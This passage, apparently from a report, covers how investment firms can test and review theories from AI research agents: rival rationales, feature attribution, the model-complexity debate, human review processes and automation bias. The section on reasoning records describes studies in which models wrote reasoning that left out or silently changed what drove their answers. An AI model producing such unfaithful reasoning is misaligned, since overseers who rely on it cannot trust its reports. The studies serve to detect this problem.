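The harm comes from presenting an explanation as if it came before the data when it came after. Looking at data first and explaining it later is fine, and a good deal of science began that way. Novy-Marx and Velikov give the example of Newton, who by legend saw an apple fall before he had a theory of gravity. His theory earned its standing because it also accounted for the tides and the movement of the planets. They add that journals encourage after-the-fact theorising, because referees and editors often ask for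 an "economic story" even when somebody else would be better placed to supply one. This may partly explain why published theories did so little for later returns.

In *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025), Chen argues that theorising after seeing the result is usually better than theorising before it. He accepts that it is worse if the only aim is an unbiased estimate, but researchers usually also want to find a good idea, which involves a trade-off. Starting with a theory lets them use the data to weed out bad theories, which he calls Darwinian learning, while starting with the data helps them form a better theory, which he calls statistical learning. He thinks statistical learning usually matters more when datasets are large.

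An investment firm needs a good idea, and it needs an unbiased estimate to decide how much money to risk. It can get both by using different data for each. The agent can examine the design data and revise its explanation as often as it likes. The explanation then has to predict something in data that neither the agent nor anyone at the firm has examined.

### Two rationales for one rebound

Suppose the winning theory in the running example is that large US shares that have fallen over five days on unusually heavy trading will beat other shares over the next week. The agent's rationale is forced selling. When clients withdraw money from a fund, the fund has to sell shares quickly, which pushes their prices too low. The prices recover once the selling stops.

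A colleague proposes overreaction instead. Bad news comes out, investors panic and sell too much, and the price recovers when they calm down. Both explanations fit the backtest equally well, so it cannot help in choosing between them, but they predict different results elsewhere.

| Test | Forced selling predicts | Overreaction predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Type of company: shares held mainly by funds that are losing clients, compared with other shares | A rebound mainly in the first group | A similar rebound in both groups |
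| News: falls that follow company news, compared with falls that don't | A rebound mainly when there was no news | A rebound only after news |
| Another market, where pension schemes own most shares and savers cannot withdraw early | Little or no rebound | A similar rebound |
| A new rule that lets funds spread large withdrawals over a month | A smaller rebound once the rule applies | No change |

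The firm should reject forced selling if the rebound is equally large in both groups of companies, and reject overreaction if the rebound appears only in shares held by shrinking funds. A rebound in the pension market counts against forced selling, as does one that stays the same after the new rule. A rebound that shrinks under the new rule counts against overreaction. If the new data on US companies show no rebound, with or without news, both explanations fail and the original pattern was probably luck.

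Both causes can operate at once, so results will often fall somewhere in between, and the firm also needs to say what size of effect it expects. Suppose forced selling implies that the rebound is 0.3 percentage points a week larger in the first group of companies, and that the weekly gap between the groups has a volatility of 1.5 points. The firm then needs about 100 weeks of data for an expected t-statistic of 2, and nearly four years for an 80% chance of reaching it. The firm could choose to reject forced selling only if the 95% interval for the gap lies entirely below, say, 0.15 points, so that it doesn't reject the explanation just because the test was short.

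The firm may not have to wait four years. The agent searched only the 500 largest US companies from 2019 to 2023, so smaller companies and earlier decades are still unused. A rationale is most valuable here, because the firm can use it to identify which old data can provide a new test. However, the language model may have read about those years, so a rule that has not yet taken effect gives a cleaner test.

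The firm can learn far more from comparing the two groups of companies than from a persuasive paragraph. If the 55% chance that the pattern is real is divided equally between the two rationales, forced selling and overreaction each have a 27.5% chance of being right. The test has an 80% chance of passing if forced selling is right and a 2.5% chance if overreaction is right or the pattern is luck.

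| | Before the test | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced selling | 27% | 92% | 7% |
| Overreaction | 27% | 3% | 35% |
| Luck | 45% | 5% | 58% |

These figures are rough because they assume that 5% of theories are real and that there are only two possible causes. A third cause, such as dealers who demand a discount to hold volatile shares, might also produce a larger rebound in the first group. Still, passing the test multiplies the odds by 32, while the fairly discerning reviewers imagined earlier could only double them.

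The test also needs data that can be used to distinguish a fund that had to sell from an investor who chose to. The agent's formula can't be used to distinguish them because it contains only prices and trading volume, and QuantaAlpha's "institutional" signal had the same weakness. The firm has to buy data on fund ownership and withdrawals, with the dates on which the data became public.

### The order of the record

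For any of this to count, the firm must be able to show that the prediction came before the result. The entries belong in the trial ledger, in this order:

1. Before each trial, the agent adds its rationale to the ledger entry, next to the predicted direction.
2. The system runs the trial on the design data and records the result.
3. If anyone changes the rationale after that, the new version becomes a separate entry marked as written after the result. The old version stays.
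4. For a theory that the firm might trade, a different person or model writes at least one rival rationale.
5. The reviewers list the predictions on which the rationales disagree. For each one they name the unused data, the smallest effect that matters and the result that would reject each rationale.
6. Someone checks that nobody has already run these tests, and the system locks the entry.
7. The firm runs each test once and records every outcome, including the inconclusive ones.

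The firm has to fix the number of predictions at step 5. If the agent makes ten and the firm treats any one pass as confirmation, a worthless theory has about a 22% chance of being confirmed. If a rationale fails and the agent revises it, the revised version goes back to step 3 and needs new predictions and fresh data. The timestamps prove when the agent wrote a rationale, but not that the rationale guided its search.

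Sometimes a pattern will hold up in new data while every rationale for it fails. Chen and colleagues found that signals without a clear explanation lasted at least as well as the rest, which suggests that a lack of explanation is no reason to call the pattern false. Asness would probably trade it and Lueck would not. A firm that trades it doesn't know which economic conditions the pattern depends on, so it can't use them to decide when to stop. It should therefore set a loss limit before the first trade and invest less than it would in a pattern whose cause it had tested.

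## Explaining opaque models and reading reasoning records

The forced-selling rationale explains the market but not what a trading model does. If the firm combines its signals in a statistical model, as QuantaAlpha does, that model may give the forced-selling signal almost no weight, and the firm may end up buying shares because of other signals. To find out, someone has to explain the model by working out which inputs moved a forecast and by how much.

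A firm can explain accurately how a model works without having a sound theory of why it should make money, or have a sound theory that does not describe the model. An accurate account of an overfitted model is no reason to trade on it, and a true theory about forced selling does not help if the model's predictions actually come from a misdated column of data.

### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

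Feature attribution splits a forecast into amounts credited to each input. The most common method is based on the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's proposal for dividing a team's winnings fairly. The reviewer reveals the inputs to the model one at a time and records how much the forecast changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average change it produces across all possible orders.

Take a model with two signals, a company's profit growth in the latest quarter and the recent change in analysts' profit forecasts. Both use a scale on which 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation better, and their correlation across companies is 0.8. The fitted model is very simple, although the reviewer doesn't know it:

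forecast return next month (%) = 0.10 × profit growth

The model uses nothing from the analysts. The average forecast is zero, and a share that scores 2 on both signals gets a forecast of 0.20%, so the amount to divide is the full 0.20%.

The answer depends on what the method assumes about a signal that is not yet known. One version uses the best guess based on the known signals. If the analysts' score is 2, the best guess for profit growth is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, which gives a forecast of 0.16%.

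| Order in which signals become known | Credit to profit growth | Credit to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Profit growth, then analysts | 0.20% | 0% |
| Analysts, then profit growth | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.12% | 0.08% |

The analysts' signal gets 40% of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. Another version fills in the unknown signal regardless of the known one's value, here with its average of zero, and correctly gives profit growth the whole 0.20%. But it has to run the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as excellent profits with pessimistic analysts. A complicated model can produce nonsensical outputs for such cases, which affect the credit even though they never affect a trade.

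Correlated signals cause another problem, whichever version is used. A second model multiplies each signal by 0.05, and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.95 with the first model's. A few years of noisy returns would rarely show which model is better, yet in the second model the two signals get equal credit. If the firm refits its model every month, the credit can move from one signal to the other while the trades barely change.

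Attribution works best for finding data errors. With Amazon's misdated results from 2020, for example, a reviewer who plots the credit day by day will see the share given to profit growth jump on 1 April, four weeks before the company reported. Averages over the whole sample reveal much less, because the version in the table would show two plausible signals splitting the credit 60:40. The surest check is to move the suspect data to their true publication dates and rerun the backtest.

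### Stand-in models

A reviewer can also train a small, readable model to reproduce the large model's forecasts, rather than to predict returns, and read the small model instead. A decision tree with a dozen branches is a typical choice.

The first split in a tree of this kind might be whether the database has an employee count for the company, which is not where a sensible theory would start. The reviewer asks the vendor and learns that it began collecting employee counts in 2022 and filled in earlier years only for companies that still existed. A count for 2019 therefore means that the company survived long enough to be included, and the large model has been trading on that information.

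If the large model gives profit growth and analysts' views equal weight, the tree can branch on either and lose little accuracy. A tree fitted to another year's data may branch on the other, and a reviewer could easily mistake the switch for a change of strategy.

The stand-in also has to match the large model during crises and on the largest trades. March 2020 had 22 trading days, less than 2% of the five years in the running example. A tree could disagree with the large model on most of those days and still match it very well on average, so the reviewer should measure the match separately for each of these cases.

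### Models that people can read directly

A short formula, a small decision tree or a weighted sum of a few signals needs no separate model to explain it, because the reviewer can read the trading model directly. A data error often shows up as an effect with an absurd size or sign. If a coefficient implies that a modest rise in trading volume adds 5% to next month's return, the volume figures probably come from next month.

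Correlated signals make coefficients unreliable too. When two signals have a correlation of 0.8, each coefficient's standard error is 1.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and at a correlation of 0.95 it is 3.2 times. One of the coefficients can then come out negative by chance. If it is the one on good news from analysts, someone may invent a reason why such news predicts losses.

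Models also become harder to read as they grow. Hardly anyone can follow a sum of 150 signals, even though a sum of five is easy to follow. A simple form also doesn't protect against careless inputs. In *Quants ‘running into walls’ with AI interpretability*, an article that predates research agents, Joseph Simonian, then at Natixis Investment Managers, warned that people can put any variable they like into a tree-based model and get output that looks reasonable on the surface.

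### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

When a language model picks a trade from the news, its input is thousands of words long, and working out how much each word contributed is unwieldy. Most people read the model's written reasoning instead. That reasoning is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Researchers test this by altering something and checking whether the answer changes.

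*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a prompt for an invented historical timeline that contradicted President Wilson's real neutrality. The model planned the timeline's geopolitics in its reasoning, but in 27 of 30 samples it left out how it would portray Wilson. In the other three, it stated his neutrality as a fact without mentioning that the prompt contradicted it. A person who read only the reasoning would have missed an important part of the decision. The paper also cites Arcuschin and colleagues, who found frontier models plainly contradicting themselves, such as by answering yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?".

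When the researchers ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, tools that inspect the model's internal workings still gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone. They think the visible reasoning probably helped the people or programs that had only the transcript.

An investment firm could easily copy two other designs. *RFEval* (2026) plants a flaw in a model's reasoning. The response counts as faithful if the model follows the flaw to a wrong answer or corrects it openly, and unfaithful if the model corrects it silently, so a correct answer can come with an unfaithful record. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a second model the original question and the first model's answer and explanation, then asks it to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. A good explanation should make that prediction easier.

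The evidence from financial tasks is thinner. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) extracted the intended direction from trading agents' written plans and insights and compared it with what they did next. The intentions predicted both price forecasts and trades, with t-statistics above 37 for the trades. The paper concludes that the reasoning drives the beliefs, but a correlation can't establish that, because the same model wrote the plan and made the trade from the same information. A preference for famous companies, for example, could have produced both. The result does rule out that the plans were unrelated to the trades. Editing the plans and checking whether the trades change would test the causal claim.

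In financial sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is good or bad news, reasoning before answering may even make results worse. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) found that models agreed better with human judgements when they answered first and explained afterwards. An explanation written after the answer cannot have produced it, so the explanations from the better-performing set-up can only be justifications. However, the study compared the models' answers with human consensus, not with later returns.

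### What a reasoning log can establish

A complete log with reliable timestamps shows which documents the model received, which tools it used, what it wrote, and when. A reviewer can use the log to find a misread figure or a citation of a report that did not yet exist, even if the model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached its conclusion.

A log cannot show that the stated reason caused the trade, or that nothing else did, so the firm needs to run an experiment. Suppose a model writes that it is buying a retailer because profit margins rose. The firm runs the same decision 30 times, and the model buys in 27 of them. The firm then changes the margins from rising to falling, changes nothing else, and runs the decision 30 more times. If the model buys eight times, the margins mattered. If it buys 24 times, the small drop could be chance, and the firm should look for another cause.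 It could next replace the company's name to test whether that affects the decision, even if the reasoning never mentions the name.

The faithfulness of reasoning records matters less for a research agent that writes formulas than for a model that trades directly, because the firm trades on the formula and can read it regardless of how the agent arrived at it.

### Bridgewater's case for explainability

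Bridgewater claims that explanations improve machines as well as helping people supervise them. On its AIA Labs page, it describes explainability as "a capability that makes them better" and compares investing with mathematics, where models solve hard problems more reliably if they write out the steps. It argues that reasoning traces help ensure that a system uses the right information in the right way, help the system learn, and let people find errors. It also wants clients and policymakers to be able to question the logic.

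The page doesn't compare versions of the system with and without reasoning traces. Its comparison with mathematics is limited, because a student or a program can check each line of a proof, but nobody can check a line such as "investors will probably see this as temporary", and the eventual return is weak evidence of whether it was right. Chen and Wang's comparison is close to a direct test of the claim, because they kept the information, prompt and portfolio rules fixed, and it found no clear gain from extra reasoning. *Trading-R1* (2025), which describes a model trained for trading, warns that longer reasoning can amplify invented facts, because each step builds on the text before it.

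These results don't refute Bridgewater's argument, which makes an exception for questions that a system can answer in one step. Judging a headline is probably one of those. Working out how an oil shock would affect inflation, interest rates and then bonds takes several steps, and writing them down is more likely to help. The claim about finding errors is the most convincing, because a reader can spot a wrong inflation figure in a trace even if the trace is incomplete. The claim about governance depends more on faithfulness, because a policymaker who questions a justification learns little about what the system will do next if the justification doesn't reflect how the system reached its answer.

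### The case for very large models

A firm that insists on models people can read may give up some profit. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) makes an influential argument that it does, claiming to prove that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations.

In their main experiment, which is deliberately extreme, a model forecasts the next month's return on the US stock market from 15 variables, such as the dividend yield and inflation. Each monthly forecast uses only the previous 12 months of data. The model turns the 15 variables into as many as 12,000 "random features", each a sine or cosine wave of a randomly weighted sum of the variables, and then fits a coefficient to every feature. The size of the forecast determines how much of the market to hold.

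Textbook statistics predicts that adding features will eventually make forecasts very poor, and this happens at 12 features, when the model has as many features as months of data. Only one set of coefficients then fits the past exactly, and those coefficients tend to be enormous. Beyond that point many sets fit exactly, and the method picks the one with the smallest coefficients. More features give it more sets to choose from, so the coefficients shrink and the forecasts become steadier. The larger model can also approximate the true relationship more closely. In the lecture slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) reports a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 for the largest model and an alpha with a t-statistic of 2.9. He advises using as many features as one can compute, but adds that this is "not license to add arbitrary predictors".

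### What the 12,000 features were doing

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, rewrote the model's arithmetic in a form that people can read. With far more features than months, the forecast is a weighted average of the past 12 monthly returns. The weights depend on how closely each past month's variables resemble today's:

similarity = exp(−2 × distance²)

A month whose variables are at a distance of 0.5 from today's has a similarity of 0.61, and a month at a distance of 1 has a similarity of 0.14. The final weights also account for how similar the past months are to each other. Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones, and the model ends up buying after recent rises. In turbulent times the variables move further apart, every similarity falls, and the model takes smaller positions.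 Nagel calls the result volatility-timed momentum.

He then built that strategy directly. It weights the latest month's return at 15%, with the weights declining steadily to 1% for the oldest month, and divides the total by the recent variance of the 15 variables. Its alpha had a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the large model with 12,000 features in his version of the test. After he controlled for the simple strategy, the large model's alpha fell by about two-thirds and its t-statistic dropped to 0.9.

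This could still mean that the large model had learned momentum from the data. Nagel tested this by adding an artificial component to the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. The model kept trading on momentum and lost money. In another test, he removed most of the predictive content from the 15 variables but kept their slow movement and changing volatility, and the model did nearly as well as before.

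The episode shows why it matters to explain the model separately from the market. Kelly and his co-authors noticed that the strategy sold shares before recessions and wrote that it "learns to divest leading up to recessions". In Nagel's account, the strategy learned nothing about recessions and cut its positions whenever the variables became volatile, which tends to happen around recessions.

Other critics reached similar conclusions with different methods. *Is Complexity Virtuous?* (Elmore and Strauss, 2025) found that with a heavy penalty on large coefficients, the forecasts had a 97.5% correlation with a plain 12-month average of past returns. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a constant term to the model, which lets it forecast the past average, and compared Sharpe ratios.

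| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 features, with the original study's preferred penalty | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Average of the past 12 months' returns | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The large model barely differed from the average, and since 1975 both have done worse than holding the market. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty from the data, the 12,000-feature model typically behaved like one with about 2.5 free parameters, which makes it a small model by the measure that matters for overfitting. They also replaced the features with blocks from randomly chosen dates, and about two-thirds of these scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one.

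### The replies

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud defend the original work and say that the challenges have little bearing on its theory or findings. They distinguish the number of parameters from effective complexity, and regard the shrinkage as part of how large models work. On that view, a figure of 2.5 does not count against the original work.

The constant term is a central point of dispute. According to a set of Korean seminar slides, *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud say they left it out on purpose, to stop the model from simply following momentum. Buncic got higher Sharpe ratios from simple models by averaging the forecasts from many random draws. Kelly and Malamud reply, according to the same slides, that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. This is a fair point about Buncic's comparison, but their defence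 of the missing constant doesn't answer Nagel, whose large model had no constant and followed momentum anyway.

A more ambitious reply is that large models are finding only a small part of what is there. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, derive a lower limit on true predictability:

true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

R² is the share of the variation in returns that a forecast explains, and L measures how much a model's forecasts suffer from fitting noise. If L is 0.32, a model with no real signal should have an R² of −32% on new data. A measured R² of −5% is bad but better than noise alone would give, and the formula puts true predictability at 20% or more. For the US market, the reported limit is at least 20%, although the best models achieve an R² of 1% to 2% a month.

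It would be remarkable if a fifth of the market's monthly variation were predictable, and there are reasons to doubt it. The proof assumes that the unpredictable part of returns is equally variable at all times, but real markets go through calm and turbulent spells. Even if the limit is right, it implies that a pattern exists without identifying it, so nobody can trade on it.

Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, takes a position between the two camps. A random-feature model can't beat a forecast of zero below a certain penalty, however strong the signal, but above that penalty it can under some conditions. The model needs a stronger signal if the relationship between the variables and returns changes over time, and extra features worsen the damage when the signal weakens after training. There may also be little reason to use so many features. *Overparametrized models with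 posterior drift* (2025) notes that in the original study's data, adding features stops helping beyond 50 per month of data, or 600 features rather than 12,000.

Nagel's account of the mechanism is convincing for market timing with a year of data. About a third of the alpha remained, and his test could not distinguish it from zero, so a small genuine gain is still possible. His account is much less informative about large models trained on thousands of shares over decades, which have far more data to learn from. Nagel thinks his argument only partly applies to them.

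### What a firm gives up

Even supporters expect moderate gains. AQR, where Kelly works and which Malamud advises, calls the improvements "real but modest" on its *Machine Learning* page. *Algometrics* (2026) cites research in which tree-based models, which are easier to interpret, did about as well as deep neural networks. But the deep learning model TRA beat every other method in the QuantaAlpha comparison, though it later lost money in cryptocurrencies.

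Firms have disagreed about this trade-off for years. The article that quotes Simonian reports that BlackRock shelved some neural-network models of liquidity risk because they were hard to interpret. It also reports the opposite view of Dario Villani, a hedge fund founder, who thinks machine learning's advantage is that it finds patterns people could not know intuitively.

A firm can seldom tell from its own returns whether an opaque model performs better than a readable one. If the opaque model has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, the readable one has 0.5 and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the difference would take about 80 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. At 10% volatility, the opaque model would return an extra 1% a year, which is well worth having if it exists. But the firm would be taking that gain largely on trust, and errors would be harder to find from the first day.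 A reasonable compromise is to run the readable model alongside the opaque one and investigate the trades on which they disagree most.

### Matching the explanation to the question

| Question | Most useful explanation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a bug? | Attribution by input and date, then a rerun with the suspect data corrected | A correlated signal takes part of the credit |
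| How large should the risk limit be? | A stand-in model, checked against the real one in crises | A good average match hides rare behaviour |
| What should clients hear? | A readable model, or a stand-in with a plain statement of how closely it matches | Clients take a simplification for the whole model |
| Is the theory true? | A market explanation that predicts something new | Reviewers mistake a clear account of the model for evidence about the market |

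Nagel's simple strategy could serve for several of these, and it is more useful to a risk manager or a client than a list of 12,000 coefficients. A risk manager who knows that the large model is close to volatility-timed momentum will expect its biggest positions after a calm, rising year, and can limit them in case the market falls suddenly. A client can understand that the fund buys more after prices rise and less when economic indicators fluctuate widely.

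An explanation of the model can give a firm good reason to reject a theory, for example by showing that the profit comes from a misdated column or that the formula has nothing to do with the stated rationale. It can't give the firm good reason to accept a theory, but it can show which theory to test. Once the firm knows that its model is trading on momentum, it can test momentum itself in other countries and earlier decades instead of having to judge 12,000 features on 12 months of data.

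## Organising human review

A readable explanation helps only if someone has the time to read it and the authority to reject the theory. A research agent can produce more theories in a day than a person can judge properly in a month. The quality of review therefore depends heavily on how many theories the firm sends to reviewers, what it shows them, and in what order.

### Man Group's AlphaGPT

Man Group has described how it organises human review more fully than most firms. Its quantitative share-trading unit, Man Numeric, began using AlphaGPT in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025). AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, an interview with Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager there, gives the fullest account of the review.

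AlphaGPT first generates a hypothesis and a rationale for it, then writes the code and runs the backtest. Neither the system nor a human researcher may change the hypothesis once backtesting starts, and nobody may reverse a signal after seeing it lose. Developers inspect the code line by line before the firm implements it. An investment committee then applies its thresholds, which Fang says are the same as for human research. Once a signal is live, the firm compares its performance with the research results and the expected decay.

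By 2025 the committee had approved several dozen signals for live trading, according to Hedgeweek. A year later Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, said in a podcast interview that 15 or 20 models had been approved (transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*). The figures may be compatible, since a model can combine several signals. Neither figure comes with the number of theories AlphaGPT proposed, so outsiders can't work out how strict the committee is.

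All of this is the firm's own account, which includes no returns for the approved signals. It is also unclear when people first get involved. Fang says people review every step, but according to AI Street's introduction, the system finishes its backtests before anyone sees the output. If the introduction is right, reviewers already know the backtest results when they judge each hypothesis.

Line-by-line inspection may also be hard to sustain. Tushara Fernando, the firm's head of data and AI, said in the same podcast that he wants to hire people who are "happy not to be in the weeds or in the loop". That preference suits someone automating a process, but inspecting code requires close attention to detail.

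### Citadel's advice to its stock pickers

Citadel, another large hedge fund firm, gives nearly the opposite advice to its fundamental teams, which pick shares by studying companies. According to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, the firm encourages these teams to use AI to challenge their investment ideas and prepare for meetings, but not to form the ideas. In Citadel's *Umesh Subramanian at Enterprise Data Tech Summit* (2025), the firm's chief technology officer at the time called handing a person's judgement to a machine "one good way to lose money". He thought AI helped investors see the present more clearly but did not predict the future.

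His warning was mainly about discretionary investing. He said that Citadel's systematic businesses had for years used machine learning to find alpha. The line is also less clear in practice than in the advice. Hedgeweek reports that some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that do independent research.

When a person writes the thesis and a model critiques it, the number of theses stays small, and a bad objection from the model usually wastes only an hour of checking. The danger is that a weak model finds no flaws and the analyst takes this as support for the thesis. The firm also gives up the main attraction of a research agent, which is that it can search more widely than people can. A firm that wants the wider search has to handle many more theses.

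### Why volume matters

Suppose a research agent produces 1,000 theories, of which 10 are sound. The reviewers are quite good, approving 80% of the sound theories and only 10% of the unsound ones. They will approve 8 sound theories and 99 unsound ones, so only about 7% of approved theories are sound.

If human analysts had brought the same reviewers 100 theories, 10 of them sound, the reviewers would have approved 8 sound theories and 9 unsound ones. Nearly half of the approved theories would have been sound, with no change in the reviewers' skill or standards. AlphaGPT's signals meet the same thresholds as human research, but this is only partly reassuring, because the approved signals are equally reliable only if the machine's proposals are sound as often as the analysts' were.

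Screening theories before human review changes the result a great deal. Suppose an automatic test on unused data passes 80% of sound theories and 5% of unsound ones, and its errors are independent of the reviewers' errors. The reviewers then see 8 sound theories and about 50 unsound ones, and approve 6.4 of the sound ones and 5 of the unsound ones. The test also removes 1.6 sound theories that the reviewers would have approved.

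| Arrangement | Sound theories approved | Unsound theories approved | Share of approved theories that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Two reviewers with identical blind spots | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 6.4 | 10 | 39% |
| Independent screen, then one reviewer | 6.4 | 5 | 56% |
| Independent screen, then two independent reviewers | 5.1 | 0.5 | 91% |

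A second reviewer with the same blind spots as the first approves the same theories, so the firm pays for a review that adds nothing. Real colleagues share some blind spots but not all. If the second reviewer approves half of the unsound theories that got past the first, and 90% of the sound ones, the share of approved theories that are sound rises only to 13%.

Putting the screen after the reviewers would give the same final numbers if the reviewers stayed as accurate. But they would have to judge 1,000 theories instead of 58, and tired reviewers make more mistakes. If they approved 20% of the unsound theories, 198 would pass review.

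The screen and the reviewer also stop being independent if both rely on the same backtest. An unsound theory that passes a backtest has a good-looking chart, so a reviewer who sees the chart will find the theory harder to reject than an average one. Suppose the reviewer now approves half of the 50 unsound theories and 90% of the 8 sound ones. The firm then has 25 unsound theories and 7 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of the approved theories are sound.

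### When 158 analyses agree

A firm short of reviewers will be tempted to use another language model as the second reviewer. AlphaGPT already works partly this way; Collier describes agents that evaluate the output of earlier agents. Fang also argues that the model is less prone to the firm's blind spots, because people who work side by side start to think alike and the model isn't part of that group.

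The best evidence on this comes from *AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026). An earlier project had given 164 teams of human researchers the same 720 million trades in a European share-index future and asked each to test the same six hypotheses, such as whether the market had become more efficient over time. Huang and colleagues gave the same instructions to an agent running on GPT-5.2 and collected 158 runs. They then compared the choices that the teams and the agent had made in their analyses. The table shows some of those choices for the hypothesis about market efficiency.

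| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Measure change by fitting a straight-line trend | 36% | 100% |
| Measure change by averaging relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Remove or cap extreme values | 34% | 0% |
| Leave out the start and end of the trading day | 24% | 0% |
| Analyse the data day by day | 32% | 1% |

The AI estimates were correspondingly close together on most hypotheses. For the share of trading done on behalf of clients, the middle half of the AI estimates spanned 0.1 percentage points a year, compared with 1.2 for the human teams. On one hypothesis, about the types of orders clients used, the AI estimates were more spread out than the human ones. The typical AI estimate also tended to differ from the typical human one on the more complicated hypotheses. Comparing the AI runs with only the eight best human entries made little difference.

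Huang and colleagues take no position on whether the human teams or the AI were right, but the AI probably did better in one respect. Many human teams, but no AI runs, averaged daily percentage changes and scaled the result up to a year, which biases the estimate downwards.

But the runs agreed largely because they had all made the same choices. If the straight-line trend is a poor choice for some dataset, all 158 runs will be wrong, and a reviewer who sees 158 similar answers will be very confident in them. The study therefore gives a strong reason to treat agreement between runs of one model as weak confirmation. Three other OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, made similar choices.

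The set-up may explain part of the pattern. The trades were confidential, so the agent wrote its code from a description of the data without seeing the data. It couldn't plot the trades and notice an absurd price, as a human researcher could, so it had less reason to remove one. Agents with full access might clean their data more often.

Using a model from a different company may help less than hoped. Klement, in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, describes work by Andrew Lo of MIT and colleagues, who gave seven models 64 scenarios about a share. In Klement's account, models from different companies tend to give similar answers, and the more capable ones change their answers less when the facts change. The nine models in *Quant-Arena* agreed less than this suggests, so a firm should measure how much its own models' answers overlap before counting their votes.

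On market efficiency, a quarter of the human teams reported a decline of more than 6.2% a year and another quarter reported a rise of at least 0.5%. A single human replication could have landed almost anywhere in that range. A firm learns more by listing the choices that could reasonably go either way and having the agent run the alternatives. In the running example, this would mean testing the winning theory with and without extreme days, and with returns measured over four days or six. A theory that holds up under only one combination is probably overfitted. As with any search, the firm has to fix the list beforehand and must not pick the best result.

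### How people respond to a machine's advice

According to Hedgeweek, Man Group's chief investment officer, Greg Bond, warned in October 2026 against "cognitive surrender", by which he meant that employees can come to rely too much on AI output. The term comes from Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, whose experiments used puzzles. The results of an experiment with investors were less alarming.

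Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied 400 South Korean employees who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. Each divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Half then saw an aggressive portfolio recommended by GPT-4 Turbo and half saw a cautious one recommended by GPT-4o, although both models had worked from the same information. All the participants could then change their own portfolios.

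About 81% of the participants changed their portfolios. Nearly all of them moved towards the advice, but on average only about halfway. Across all participants, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations was reflected in the final portfolios. People who received the aggressive advice took more risk, with no detectable change in their Sharpe ratios. A short written rationale made no detectable difference to how far people followed the advice.

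The savers gave the model's advice some weight, so the risk they took depended partly on which model happened to advise them. An investment committee might behave differently, because its members are professionals and it often has to approve or reject a theory rather than accept it in part.

Shaw and Nave's results are worse. They gave participants puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as what a ball costs if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more. (Ten cents is tempting, but the answer is five.) Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), compared with people without a chatbot, those who consulted it were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less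 accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot raised participants' confidence even though it was wrong about half the time.

In the third experiment reported in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others, but still accepted more than half of it. Because they received the bonus and the feedback together, we can't tell which of them helped. Quick feedback is also hard for an investment firm to give, because it may take ten years to find out from the market whether a reviewer was right.

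A reviewer also needs to be able to say that the evidence is insufficient. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid them for accuracy. The AI in that study was wrong almost every time, so the effect may differ with a model that is usually right.

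Over-reliance of this kind is older than language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it automation bias and cites evidence from aviation and medical diagnosis. It notes that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. This is a problem for a fund because early results from a trading rule are mostly luck. A worthless rule makes money before costs in its first year about half the time, and a committee whose first few approvals happen to do well may review the next hundred less carefully.

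### When people overrule a good model

People can also trust a model too little. Choi and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm than on human judgement even though the algorithm performed better, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. They also cite Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people combine their own forecast with an algorithm's, but barely adjust the weight they give the algorithm's forecast to how informative it is. If investment staff do the same, they will rely too much on bad models and too little on good ones.

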